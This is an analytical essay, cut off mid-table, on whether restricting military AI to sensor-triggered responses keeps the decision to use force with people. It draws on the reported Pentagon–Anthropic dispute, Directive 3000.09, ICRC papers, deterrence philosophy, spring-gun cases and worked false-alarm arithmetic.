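# Does Limiting Military AI to Triggered Responses Leave the Choice with People?

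## The claim and the terms it depends on

A triggered response is a use of force that a machine starts when its sensors detect a condition people set in advance. Armed forces have long used weapons that work this way, such as buried mines and ships' guns that fire by themselves on incoming missiles. The use of artificial intelligence (AI) in warning, targeting and command has revived an old argument about these weapons. According to this argument, a machine that can only respond to an attack chooses nothing, because people fixed the trigger and the response beforehand. If the argument is sound, limiting military AI to triggered responses leaves the choice to use force with people.

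The argument was behind part of a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted the model for all lawful uses. In the winter of 2025–26, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's ban on autonomous weapons would get in the way if missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could help to stop them.

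Two reports give conflicting accounts of Amodei's reply. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, dates the exchange to early December and says it concerned hypersonic missiles. People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei's answer was to check with Anthropic during the attack. The Washington Post's report, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, places the exchange at a January meeting and says it concerned an intercontinental ballistic missile. In that report, a defence official summarised the reply as an invitation to call the company and work it out. Anthropic called this "patently false". Its spokesman told Albergotti that every draft of its proposed contract terms would have allowed missile defence and similar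 uses, and people close to the company said it had offered an explicit exception. The reports may describe two conversations, or one that people remembered differently, and both rely on sources with a stake in the dispute.

Anthropic and the Pentagon hardly differed on missile defence. According to Albergotti, Amodei told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 24 February that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate it. Two days later Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused to give up the two restrictions, and President Trump then ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology. Nobody in either report argues that a person must approve each shot at an incoming missile.

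The exception for missile defence is a little surprising. Amodei's statement defines fully autonomous weapons as those that pick and attack their targets with no person involved, and it gives the unreliability of current AI as a reason for withholding Claude from them. An interceptor that picks out warheads and fires at them with nobody approving or supervising fits that definition, which is presumably why missile defence needed an exception. The exception felt natural because nobody is aboard the missile, it is already on its way, and hardly anyone would order the defenders to let it land, so there seems to be nothing left for a person to decide.

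But those facts are about shooting down missiles, and they don't carry over to everything that fires in response to something else. The subject can shift quickly. Michael's question, as the Post reported it, was about shooting down a missile, but the article's next sentence is about the value of speed for "detection and counterstrike", and a counterstrike hits people.

### The claim in its strongest form

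In the strongest version of the claim, people make every choice that matters before the weapon fires. They choose the trigger, which is the condition, including its threshold, that starts the response. They choose the targets, by name or by description. They also choose when to arm the system, which means switching it on so that meeting the trigger leads to the response. After that, the machine only compares readings with a threshold. It has no desires and doesn't weigh options, so on this view it no more decides to fire than a thermostat decides to heat a house.

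A better argument for the claim than the thermostat is that decisions can be better when they are made early. Engineers, lawyers and commanders can spend months on a threshold, whereas a duty officer facing a warning may have minutes. Limiting the system to responses also appears to give the initiative to the attacker, since without an attack there is nothing to respond to. And somebody is always answerable, namely whoever approved the settings and whoever armed the system.

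American policy already contains a mild version of this. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that the Pentagon's requirement of "human judgment over the use of force" means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. People can meet that standard, at least in part, before the weapon has detected anything.

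An attack is an event in the world, while a trigger is a pattern in sensor readings. People can set the pattern in advance, but they cannot ensure that it will appear only when somebody attacks, so the design does not guarantee "no attack, no shot." Similarly, people can describe targets in advance without knowing which particular objects will match the description.

It therefore helps to ask separately who or what decides whether an attack has happened, who carried it out, what the weapon will hit, and whether to hold back. The claim holds in full only if, for each one, people settled the question before arming the weapon, can still settle it afterwards, or have nothing left to settle. It could easily hold for some of these questions and fail for others.

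### Interception, return strike and pre-planned retaliation

The answers to the four questions depend on what the weapon aims at. An interception is a triggered response aimed at the incoming object itself. A standard example is the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can track and fire on a missile approaching its ship.

A return strike targets the apparent source of an attack. Suppose a radar traces a shell's path back to the gun that fired it, and the army links that radar to its own artillery so that the guns fire on the computed location without waiting for a crew. A similar weapon, the Israeli Harpy drone, has existed since the early 1990s. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes it as detecting and destroying enemy radar transmitters. The Harpy differs from a return strike because it responds to a radar signal, which shows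 where the radar is, and switching on a radar is not yet an attack.

Pre-planned retaliation means striking targets that people listed before the enemy attacked. The best-known system for this is the Soviet Union's Perimeter, whose designers wanted launch orders to reach the missiles even if a nuclear attack had killed the leadership.

| Kind of response | What people can settle before arming | What is still open when the readings meet the trigger |
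|---|---|---|
| Interception | The type of object to shoot at, the area and the period | Whether this object is of that type |
| Return strike | The type of attack that calls for an answer, and the weapon to use | Whether the attack is real, where it came from, and who or what is at that spot now |
| Pre-planned retaliation | Every target, individually | Whether the attack is real, who carried it out, and whether striking back still serves any purpose |

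How well the claim holds for each case in this table depends on which decision is being considered. For the choice of what to hit, the claim is strongest for pre-planned retaliation, because people picked every target, and weakest for interception, because nobody can identify the incoming missile in advance. For the choice of whether to strike at all, the order reverses. Holding back from an interception rarely makes sense if the missile is real, but whether to hold back from retaliation may be the most important decision anyone ever makes, and a fully automatic system gives people no chance to make it.

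The consequences of a mistake also differ. An interceptor fired at a target that isn't there usually just wastes ammunition, though accidents with defensive systems have killed the crews of friendly aircraft. A mistaken retaliatory strike hits whoever is at the coordinates, and if the other side never attacked, it would be the first attack of the war.

### From sensor to weapon

Military writers use the term "kill chain" for the steps between the first signal and the shot. Five are enough here: detect, classify, attribute, decide and release. A base that may be under missile attack serves as an example.

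The system detects an object when a radar return or a flash of heat stands out from the background by more than a set amount. It then classifies the object by comparing its speed, course, size or shape with a target profile, the pattern of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target. Attributing the attack means working out where the object came from and who sent it. The next step is deciding whether to use force, against what, and when. Release is the physical act of firing.

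A person who goes through these steps can pause at any of them. An officer may be quite sure that the object is a missile and still wait, because the launch might have been a test that went wrong. In an armed automatic system, the fourth step is not separate. Whoever armed it adopted the rule "if the readings match, fire", so classifying the object also determines whether the system fires. Defenders of the claim describe this as a decision made earlier. That seems right about the rule, but it leaves open whether anyone made a decision about this particular object, given whatever else was known by then.

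Some responses require more attribution than others. A ship's crew can shoot down a missile without knowing who launched it, provided they know it isn't friendly. A return strike requires knowing where the attack came from. Pre-planned retaliation requires knowing who was responsible, usually a government, and radar alone can't establish that.

The steps also need not happen inside the weapon. A model such as Claude would most likely sit upstream, merging data from many sensors or advising on what they mean. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that people still picture an autonomous weapon as the drone or munition that delivers the force, although the choice of target increasingly happens in the software that directs the drones. They want the Pentagon to treat that software as a weapon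 system. Their point matters for triggered responses. People who set a temperature or a speed as the trigger know roughly what they have chosen, but if the trigger is a model's judgement that an attack is under way, they are trusting a judgement the model has not yet made.

People can stay involved in decisions to use force in two main ways. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each use of force before it happens. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a supervising person stops it. If the person does nothing, through doubt, distraction or a broken communications link, only the machine with a human on the loop will still fire. The supervisor's control therefore depends on how much time they have to intervene and what information is on the screen.

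The same machine can work either way. Just Security cites the Altius drone, which its maker, Anduril, has marketed as having an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator makes the final call on each target. Who decides depends on how the unit runs the machine, which a commander can change quickly, so inspecting the hardware is not enough to find out.

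### Directive 3000.09

The American rules for such weapons are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. A weapon with a supervisor who can override it still counts as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may find, track and identify possible targets, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to impact. The operator must keep control of target selection, which means deciding which particular object, place or group the weapon will attack.

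Nearly everything then turns on what counts as selecting, and here the glossary is strict. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group. A general class of targets, or a type such as one model of aircraft, is not. Apply this to a ship's gun that the crew has armed against anything resembling an anti-ship missile. The crew has chosen a class, and the machine picks the individual missile. By the Pentagon's own definitions the machine selects the target, so one part of the claim fails in the very case that everybody treats as easy. (The International Committee of the Red Cross draws its definition of autonomous weapons along much the same line.)

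A defender can fairly reply that these definitions were written to sort weapons for review, not as a theory of choice. But the Pentagon, which has every reason to want such weapons in service, still found that it needed to distinguish choosing a class of targets from choosing a member of that class. The distinction is not always clear. Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent to attack a particular tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The directive leaves unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one as members of the group the commander approved.

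The definitions give an even odder result for pre-planned retaliation. A system might launch missiles at a fixed list of sites whenever its sensors report an attack. People selected every site, and the machine only times the shot, which the directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to do. Under a literal reading, this system is only semi-autonomous if the planners who wrote the list count as operators. No one at the Pentagon proposes to regulate nuclear forces by that reading, but it shows that "select and engage" covers human control over what a weapon hits and barely addresses who judges that an attack has happened. The glossary has no entry for attack or attribution.

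New autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this in cases of urgent military need. Operator-supervised systems are exempt from this review if they provide "local defense" by intercepting "time-critical or saturation attacks", which leave very little time to respond or come in overwhelming numbers. These systems may attack only equipment, not people, and must be protecting bases with personnel or ships, aircraft and vehicles with people aboard. The supervising operator must be able to stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

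The exempted machines are still autonomous weapons that select and engage targets, and nothing in the exemption implies that they do not choose. Its conditions suggest other reasons for leniency: the attack is fast, the target is an object, people are in danger, and somebody can intervene. These are respectable reasons, but most of them would not apply to a return strike or an act of retaliation.

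A companion clause covers the defence of deployed vehicles and vessels that are remotely piloted or autonomous, and its wording is looser. It requires an operator's supervision and a materiel target, but it does not mention interception or the speed of the attack. A system that protected an uncrewed boat by firing at a launcher on the shore might qualify. Michael's hypothetical shield over an entire country fits the exemption badly, because it is hard to describe as local defence. If operators chose each missile to shoot at, the shield would be semi-autonomous and would need no senior review, but it probably would need one if they only supervised. The directive does not cover mines, which are among the simplest triggered weapons.

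Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review, and commanders need specific approval to use them outside the exempt purposes. Any AI in them must also be consistent with the Pentagon's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a programme from 2022. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that a Government Accountability Office audit found 29 of the programme's 64 efforts unfinished in April 2026. As of February, the office responsible had filled three of its ten posts for this work.

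The directive does not require a human in the loop, though officials often describe it as if it did. A Defense Department official described it that way to NOTUS in June 2026, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that Pentagon officials and others keep citing this nonexistent requirement. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term that can mean different things for different weapons and even for different functions within one weapon. The Pentagon does promise a human in the loop for decisions on whether to use nuclear weapons, in a statement carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, and this promise may be one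 source of the confusion.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year after that. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the reviews are to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the January 2023 text remains the one to use. The Pentagon may have revised the directive without publishing it. The law requires it to notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any change, but notifying them does not make the change public.

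The 2023 revision is a reason not to expect too much of the next one. It lengthened the document from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

Congress may go further than the Pentagon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill, which a Senate committee finished on 10 June, that would write the directive's review process into law. The draft keeps the phrase about appropriate human judgment and adds requirements that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, and that the system keep records of its target selection data and logic. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses. After a triggered response, investigators could use such records to establish at least which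 readings had set it off.

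## What a person decides when setting a trigger

A soldier who fires back at an attacker has answered several questions, some without noticing. They include whether an attack happened, who did it, whether it justifies force, and what the response should hit, how hard, and when. The soldier has also decided whether there is still a reason to hold back even if all of that is clear. When a machine starts the response, these questions still need answers, but one person no longer answers them all at one moment.

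The designer supplies the target profile and usually the threshold. The person who arms the system sets the period and the area and, for some systems, the targets and the weapon. After that, any new information comes from the sensors. A person can contribute at the time of the response only by supervising the system with the power to stop it. The table assumes such a supervisor, and without one, nobody answers the question in its last row.

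| Question | Interception | Return strike | Pre-planned retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an attack happened? | Sensor, by the designer's threshold | Sensor, by the designer's threshold | Sensor, by the designer's threshold |
| Who did it? | Hardly matters, once the system has ruled out friendly craft | Sensor gives a place; the person who arms assumes whose it is | Person who arms, by assuming it will be the expected enemy |
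| Does it justify force? | Person who arms | Person who arms | Person who arms |
| What to hit? | Designer sets the class; sensor picks out the object | Sensor | Person who arms, by adopting the planners' list |
| How hard? | Designer | Person who arms | Person who arms |
| When? | Sensor | Sensor | Sensor |
| Hold back after all? | Person at the time, if there is time | Person at the time, if there is time | Person at the time, if there is time |

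People can decide beforehand whether a certain type of attack would justify force, and how much. But a general who decides that shellfire across the border warrants shellfire in return may still feel differently about a single round from a crew that had been drinking. The system's designer and the person who arms it may also be strangers working years apart. An officer who switches on a ship's gun may not know which threshold the engineers chose, or why. So people can set both the trigger and the response without any one person having considered the whole decision.

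### Choosing a class and owning the result

Still, choosing a class of targets is a real choice. A captain who orders gunners to fire on any aircraft that comes within two miles has made a serious decision, and couldn't later blame the gunners for picking the aircraft. If anything, a machine that fires at a set threshold leaves more of the decision with the captain, since it can't have second thoughts as a gunner might.

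Philosophers call a plan like this a conditional intention, an intention to do something if a stated condition arises. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, describes a man who resolves to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again. The insult never comes, so nobody dies, but the man is as bad, or nearly as bad, as if he had been insulted and had killed his neighbour. By the same reasoning, whoever arms a trigger is responsible for the strike that would follow, even if no attack ever comes, and can't blame the machine.

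Kavka challenges this simple picture with the case of a country whose only reliable protection against nuclear attack is a sincere threat to retaliate. The threat will very probably work, and retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack the threat is meant to prevent, or less. But if the threat failed, the country would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry it out, because retaliation would kill many millions of innocent civilians and might add enough fallout to destroy the human race. Kavka concludes that the country would be right to form the intention to retaliate but wrong to act on it.

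This is possible because a deliberately formed intention both completes the act of forming it and begins the act intended. Normally the reasons for one act are also reasons for the other. In deterrence the reasons differ, because the benefit comes from having the intention and the harm comes from carrying it out.

Philosophers have disputed the conclusion in opposite ways. Anthony Kenny holds that the intention is wrong as well as the act, and David Gauthier has argued that if forming the intention is right, so is fulfilling it. If Gauthier is right, a machine that carries out a justified threat does what a rational person would have done, so automating it loses little. If Kavka is right, a person can correctly decide that a threat is worth making without deciding whether the strike would be. People can leave that second question open because they can change their minds, even though forming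 an intention commits them in certain ways, as Gerald Dworkin observes in *Nuclear Intentions* (1985). But an armed trigger turns the decision to threaten into a decision to strike.

Kavka argues that a fully rational and moral person couldn't form this intention at all, because it would mean planning to do what they know they would have conclusive reasons not to do. Such a person would first have to become worse, or else pass control to somebody vengeful or to a machine programmed to retaliate. The machine is tempting because it would carry out a retaliation that no decent person would choose when the time came. It is hard to maintain that the choice stays with people if the arrangement is meant to produce a result those people would refuse.

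### Imaginary machines that punish

Philosophers of punishment have argued about triggered responses for decades. Lawrence Alexander, in *The Doomsday Machine* (1980), imagines a satellite that detects every crime, checks the offender's state of mind and kills the guilty with a ray, even for deliberate overparking. Everybody knows about it, and nobody can stop it once it has detected a crime. Alexander compares it to a castle moat, which the owner has no duty to drain when a burglar who can't swim announces that he is coming. Alexander thinks the satellite is no worse, provided that the act is wrongful and the offender has had fair warning.

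In *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish*, Quinn (1985) aims to justify ordinary punishment. He argues that people may threaten wrongdoers to protect themselves, and may therefore set up devices that identify lawbreakers and carry out the threat mechanically. He considers using these devices morally equivalent to running a system of punishment, and concludes that punishing by hand is permissible too.

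If Quinn is right, everything that needs justifying happens when people make the threat, and it makes no moral difference who or what carries it out. That comes close to supporting the claim that triggered responses leave the choice with people. A defender of the claim could also borrow Finkelstein's (1999) description of the automatic case in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, where people settle the threat and its execution in "a single, up-front choice." But Finkelstein means this as a criticism, because the device avoids the hard problem of how to justify a particular act of violence after a threat has failed, by leaving no separate act to justify. Finkelstein therefore sets machines aside and considers only threats that somebody must choose to carry out.

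Other critics point to the same missing choice. Farrell (1990) argues in *The Justification of Deterrent Violence* that installing a retaliation device differs from making an ordinary threat because it takes the matter "out of one's own hands." Cogley (2017), in *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment*, objects that once somebody has programmed the device and a crime has occurred, "there is no further choice" about inflicting harm. Quinn himself accepts that people who deploy such devices merely foresee the harm and don't intend it. When applied to weapons, that concession is hard to reconcile with the argument from conditional intention. People who only foresee a strike can still be to blame for it, but it is harder to say that they chose it.

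Another of Alexander's examples is an even stronger objection, although he doesn't use it as one. The owner of a castle comes home to find a trespasser, who knew the risk, in the moat with the crocodiles. The owner can call them off with a whistle. If he must do so, Alexander remarks, then perhaps people have a great incentive to build a machine that nobody can stop. Automation could relieve the owner of a duty to show mercy only by taking away his opportunity to show it.

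Moving from these machines to real ones raises a larger difficulty. Alexander stipulates that the devices pose no threat to anyone who is ignorant, mistaken or legally excused. He also considers an imperfect satellite that catches only one crime in three, but it never kills the wrong person. So the thought experiments assume correct answers about whether an attack has happened and who did it. They may show that people can decide in advance how to treat real attackers, but they can't show that people have decided what happens to somebody whom a sensor mistakes for one.

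### Force triggered by the environment

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) starts from what the user of a weapon doesn't know. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines autonomous weapons much as the Pentagon does, but also explains how they work. After a person activates the weapon, it uses force when information from its sensors matches a generalized target profile. The sensors may measure heat, movement, shape, weight or something else. The weapon may be crude and needn't contain AI, so mines qualify.

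On this definition, a weapon is autonomous because it reacts to its environment. A government's promise to limit its autonomous weapons to triggered responses would therefore exclude none of them. The promise would restrict their use only if the trigger had to be an attack, and even then the machine would respond to a pattern that people associate with attacks.

The ICRC (2025) holds that users of these weapons "do not choose, and likely will not know" which person or object will set off a strike, or precisely when and where. In a later position paper, the ICRC (2026) makes the stronger claim that users cannot determine these things in advance. But in the 2025 paper, the ICRC also rejects the idea that machines decide, and insists that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack.

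The two statements are compatible, and together they reveal a gap in the argument that people must have chosen everything because the machine chooses nothing. Some outcomes may not be chosen by anyone. Here, somebody decided to activate the weapon without anyone deciding that it should hit this particular lorry.

A defender may answer that a definition can't settle what counts as a choice, and that ignorance is normal in war. An artillery officer who shells a building, for example, rarely knows exactly who is inside. The ICRC replies that the difference is one of degree. The officer has at least picked this building at this time and can ask what anybody knows about it now, while the user of an autonomous weapon must judge things that haven't happened yet.

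The ICRC legally treats every strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. The user must therefore assess in advance all the strikes that could occur over the whole area and period of operation, whatever might trigger them. In effect, people who say they made the decision at the start must actually have made it for every case that could arise. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict constraints, and only for targets whose legal status will probably stay the same between activation and strike.

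Triggers set in advance are poorly suited to human targets. A soldier may go from lawful target to protected casualty in seconds, and a sensor may not distinguish a man laying down his rifle to surrender from one about to shoulder it. A civilian who steals weapons from a base is open to attack if he means to help the enemy, but not if he means to sell them for his own profit, and no sensor measures intent. An incoming missile is much easier to decide on in advance, because it is a military object when the crew arms the gun and will still be one when it arrives. An early decision about what to hit can therefore cover a later case if the facts behind the decision will still hold. That is a good reason to accept that people choose the target in missile defence, and it doesn't depend on the weapon being defensive.

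### Target profiles and the limits around them

In the discussion paper *Target Profiles* (2019), Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises new weapons, distinguishes applying force to a "where and when" from applying it to a "what". With an ordinary gun or bomb, a commander picks a place and time because the target is there. With a sensor-triggered weapon, the commander picks a kind of thing, and the sensor's readings determine the place and time. Pre-planned retaliation mixes the two, since people choose the "where" and a sensor determines the "when".

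A target profile can include only what sensors can measure. An anti-personnel mine might explode under any weight over 10 kilograms, so a child, a cow or a lorry can set it off as well as a soldier. An anti-vehicle mine might need more than 150 kilograms, which excludes most pedestrians but doesn't distinguish a tank from a school bus. Moyes calls the profile "only an approximation of intent", and points out that the difference between the two is more likely to matter the longer the weapon operates and the more things it encounters.

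Suppose a weapon with a single shot attacks the first engine-like source of heat it finds, in an area with five tanks and fifteen cars, all equally easy to find. The chance that it attacks a tank is one in four. If only the tanks were there, it would be certain to attack one. The commander's intention, the target profile and the trigger are the same in both cases. The only difference is the traffic, which the commander may know about but didn't choose.

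Designers might also build in restraint, for example by making a weapon hold fire if it detects an ambulance nearby. Moyes is wary of this because ambulances come in many shapes, and the burden would shift to civilians to look protected, when the law presumes that they are. Commanders might also feel freer to fire into places they know little about. He is less worried about a ship's missile defence that stops shooting when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, because at sea this can happen in only a few ways. But a programmed exception covers only a condition that somebody listed beforehand, so it can't replace an officer who notices a reason to wait that nobody had thought of.

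The usual reply is that tight limits restore control. If a weapon operates for ten minutes over a small stretch of sea against objects moving at missile speed, the person who arms it can foresee nearly everything it might do. Moyes proposes limits on place, duration and amount of force, and wants the human judgement to be made soon enough before the strike to remain relevant. A 2020 report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute proposes combining controls on the weapon's settings, its surroundings and how people work with it. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* adds that human input at earlier stages can't replace control while the weapon is in use.

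Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini address the same question in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019). They reject an approach, associated with the Netherlands, in which commanders exercise control by planning the attack. They consider it too permissive, especially where civilians are present or the weapon searches for targets that nobody identified beforehand. They want people to pick the targets by default, with exceptions agreed internationally. One exception could cover systems such as the Phalanx or Israel's Iron Dome that protect occupied sites or vehicles, where a supervisor with a veto might be enough. For targets that people identified in advance, they accept that people made the targeting decision at the planning stage, but they still require somebody to approve the attack. They think human control is not meaningful if a weapon runs with no further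 human involvement after activation.

Limits restore more of a person's choice for some kinds of response than for others. They help a great deal with interception, because the response happens where the attack is, and a person can foresee most of what might happen in a small guarded area. A return strike goes wherever the sensors locate the source, which may be next to a hospital that the person arming the system doesn't know about. A boundary can rule out some of those places, but the person still won't know what is at the others. In pre-planned retaliation, the places are already fixed, but that doesn't help anyone know whether the attack is real.

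### The law on spring guns

Courts dealt with triggered weapons long before any had computers. A spring gun is a firearm set to fire when someone touches a wire or opens a door. In the English case *Bird v. Holbrook* (1828), Holbrook had set one in a walled garden after thieves took some of his valuable tulips. He put up no notice because he wanted to catch the thief. When a neighbour's peahen flew in, a nineteen-year-old named Bird climbed the wall to fetch it, and the gun shot him in the leg. The court held Holbrook liable.

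In the 1971 Iowa case *Katko v. Briney*, Edward and Bertha Briney had wired a shotgun to a bedroom door in an empty farmhouse they owned because people kept breaking in. Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and jars, opened the door and was shot in the leg. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld a $30,000 award against the Brineys. It applied the rule that an owner may use such a device against an intruder only if the owner could lawfully have inflicted the same injury in person.

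The Brineys had answered several of the seven questions beforehand. They had decided that a break-in justified force, and how much, since Edward first aimed the gun at stomach height and then lowered it at his wife's suggestion. But they had exercised no judgement about Katko, and the gun would also have shot a firefighter or a lost child. They were still responsible for his injury. Defenders of the claim are therefore right that people remain accountable for what a trigger does, but they would be wrong to infer that somebody must have decided on the shot.

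The courts also didn't treat the owner's decision to set a device as a substitute for a decision at the moment it fired. Under the Iowa rule, an owner may do with a device only what he could lawfully have done in person. In *People v. Ceballos*, a 1974 case about a pistol rigged to a garage door, the California Supreme Court explained that a person who is present may realise that deadly force isn't necessary, whereas mechanical devices are "without mercy or discretion".

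A warning can change the result. In 1820 an English court refused compensation to a trespasser who knew there were spring guns in the wood he entered, which is roughly Alexander's position, but Parliament banned most spring guns seven years later. The analogy with war is limited because soldiers may lawfully kill enemies who pose no immediate threat, while landowners may not shoot people just to protect property. Still, the Iowa test transfers quite well. An interceptor passes it easily, since a gunner on deck would be entitled to shoot down the missile. With a return strike, a gunner might be entitled to fire but still want to look first.

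### Threats that nobody can take back

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped American thinking about nuclear threats, explained why someone might want to give up the chance to check the situation before responding. The idea, which Kavka lists among the known paradoxes of deterrence, is that a person trying to deter another may do better with fewer options.

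Suppose a potential attacker gains 5 if the defender doesn't retaliate, loses 20 if the defender does, and gets 0 by not attacking. The defender loses 10 if attacked, and another 2 by retaliating. Once attacked, the defender does better not to retaliate, and the attacker expects this, so it attacks. Now suppose the defender installs a machine that retaliates automatically, and tells everyone. The attacker would lose 20 by attacking, so it doesn't attack.

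The defender still prefers not to retaliate, but the machine deters because the defender can no longer act on that preference. A retaliation trigger therefore can't make the threat believable and also leave people free not to carry it out.

A government can compromise by letting people keep a veto. Suppose the attacker puts the chance that they will use it at *q*. The expected value of attacking is then 5*q* − 20(1 − *q*), or 25*q* − 20, which is above zero only if *q* is greater than 0.8. Even a 50% chance of a veto would therefore deter the attack. But if the prize were worth 60 instead of 5, any chance above 25% would be enough to invite an attack. Keeping a veto thus leaves people part of the choice but weakens deterrence, most of all when the enemy has most to gain. Researchers have used surveys to test the separate question of whether real people find automated threats more credible.

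A government might also advertise an unstoppable machine and secretly keep an off switch. As Kavka says, deterrence depends only on what the attacker believes, though he adds that leaks or spies may expose a bluff. People then keep the choice, but a false belief about the machine deters the attacker. A government that secretly builds a machine with no switch gives up the choice and deters nobody, as Holbrook did on a small scale in his garden.

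Defenders of the claim can still reasonably answer that binding oneself is a free choice. Someone who gives a friend the car keys before a party is using their control over the evening early, while they can still think clearly. Governments could say the same about installing a retaliation trigger, which is certainly a choice.

A driver who gives a friend his keys before drinking binds only himself, for one night, against a danger he can predict. Officials who set a retaliation trigger bind their successors and endanger civilians who never agreed to it. The friend would also return the keys if the house caught fire, while an automatic trigger can't make an exception nobody planned for. The officials freely choose to set the trigger, but in doing so they prevent anyone from deciding later whether to retaliate.

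Interception doesn't involve this trade-off. If a missile shield deters anyone, it does so by making attacks fail, and the chance that defenders might decide to let a missile through won't encourage attackers much. Letting a supervisor stop an interceptor therefore barely reduces the shield's credibility. The problem is that the supervisor may not have time to do so.

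## How error rates and time limits determine what a trigger does

Whether a supervisor can stop a triggered response in time depends on how long it takes to tell a real attack from a false alarm. Designers can prevent many mistaken responses by making the system wait for stronger evidence. But stronger evidence usually takes longer to arrive, and a system that requires too much of it will miss real attacks. In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, the US Navy lieutenant Barbara Marsh (1985) describes this as a choice between two errors, where lowering the chance of one raises the chance of the other. This tradeoff holds for a given set of sensors, but better sensors can reduce the chance of both errors.

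### The threshold rule

Decision theory has a standard rule for when evidence is strong enough to act on. It starts from the likelihood ratio, *L*, which is the probability of getting a certain reading during an attack divided by the probability of getting it when there is no attack. If a reading turns up in 90% of attacks but in only 0.1% of quiet periods, *L* is 900. The system should respond only if

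*L* > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*F* / *M*)

Here *p* is the prior probability, or how likely an attack was before the reading came in. *F*, for a false response, is how much worse it is to respond than to hold back when nobody has attacked. *M*, for a missed response, is how much worse it is to hold back than to respond when somebody has.

By Bayes' theorem, the odds of an attack after the reading are *L* × *p*/(1 − *p*). Responding is better on average when these odds multiplied by *M* exceed *F*. Rearranging that condition gives the rule.

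The thresholds can be far apart, as these invented numbers show. Suppose one in every 1,000 objects on a warship's radar is a missile, the rest are birds, waves and other clutter, and a hit on the ship would be 1,000 times as bad as a wasted interceptor. The rarity of missiles and the greater harm of a hit almost cancel, so the threshold is about 1 and the crew should fire at anything that looks even slightly more like a missile than like clutter. For nuclear retaliation, suppose the chance that an attack is under way is one in a million and the two errors are equally bad. To justify retaliating, a reading must then be about a million times more likely during an attack than otherwise.

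Sensors and statistics can supply *L* and, less reliably, *p*. But nobody can measure *F*/*M*, because it expresses how much people care about one disaster compared with another. For retaliation, people don't even agree on whether *M* is positive. If Kavka is right that striking back after a failed threat would only add to the killing, holding back does no harm and no evidence is strong enough to justify retaliating. Supporters of launch on warning (launching nuclear weapons on sensor evidence before any enemy warhead has exploded) would answer that *M* includes the missiles that the attack would destroy in their silos. So two governments with identical sensors could set very different thresholds because they disagree about what retaliation is for.

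Some engineers cap the false-alarm rate and then catch as many attacks as the cap allows, which statisticians call the Neyman–Pearson approach. This lets them avoid stating how bad a false alarm is relative to a missed attack, but they still make that judgement when they choose the cap, since for any given *p* each cap implies a value of *F*/*M*.

Once somebody has entered the ratio, the system applies it to every later case. Wasting an interceptor does little harm, so *F* is usually small, but it becomes enormous if an airliner strays into the area. The trigger will keep using the old ratio unless a person changes it.

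### Two sensors in an invented example

Designers commonly guard against false alarms by requiring two different sensors to agree. In an example with invented rates, two independent sensors each give 50 false alarms a year, and the trigger needs an alarm from both within 10 minutes.

A year has 525,600 minutes, so after any false alarm from the first sensor, the chance that the second gives one within the next 10 minutes is 50 × 10/525,600, or about one in 1,000. The first sensor gives 50 false alarms a year, and either sensor can go first, so the two give false alarms within 10 minutes of each other 2 × 50 × 50 × (10/525,600), or about 0.095, times a year. The system would therefore respond to a false alarm about once every ten and a half years.

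That rate of false alarms has to be compared with the rate of real attacks. If real attacks come once in 1,000 years and the sensors never miss one, the yearly rate is 0.001, and only about 1% of triggers are genuine. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Assumptions | False triggers a year | Real attacks a year | Share of triggers that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 false alarms a year from each sensor | 0.095 | 0.001 | About 1% |
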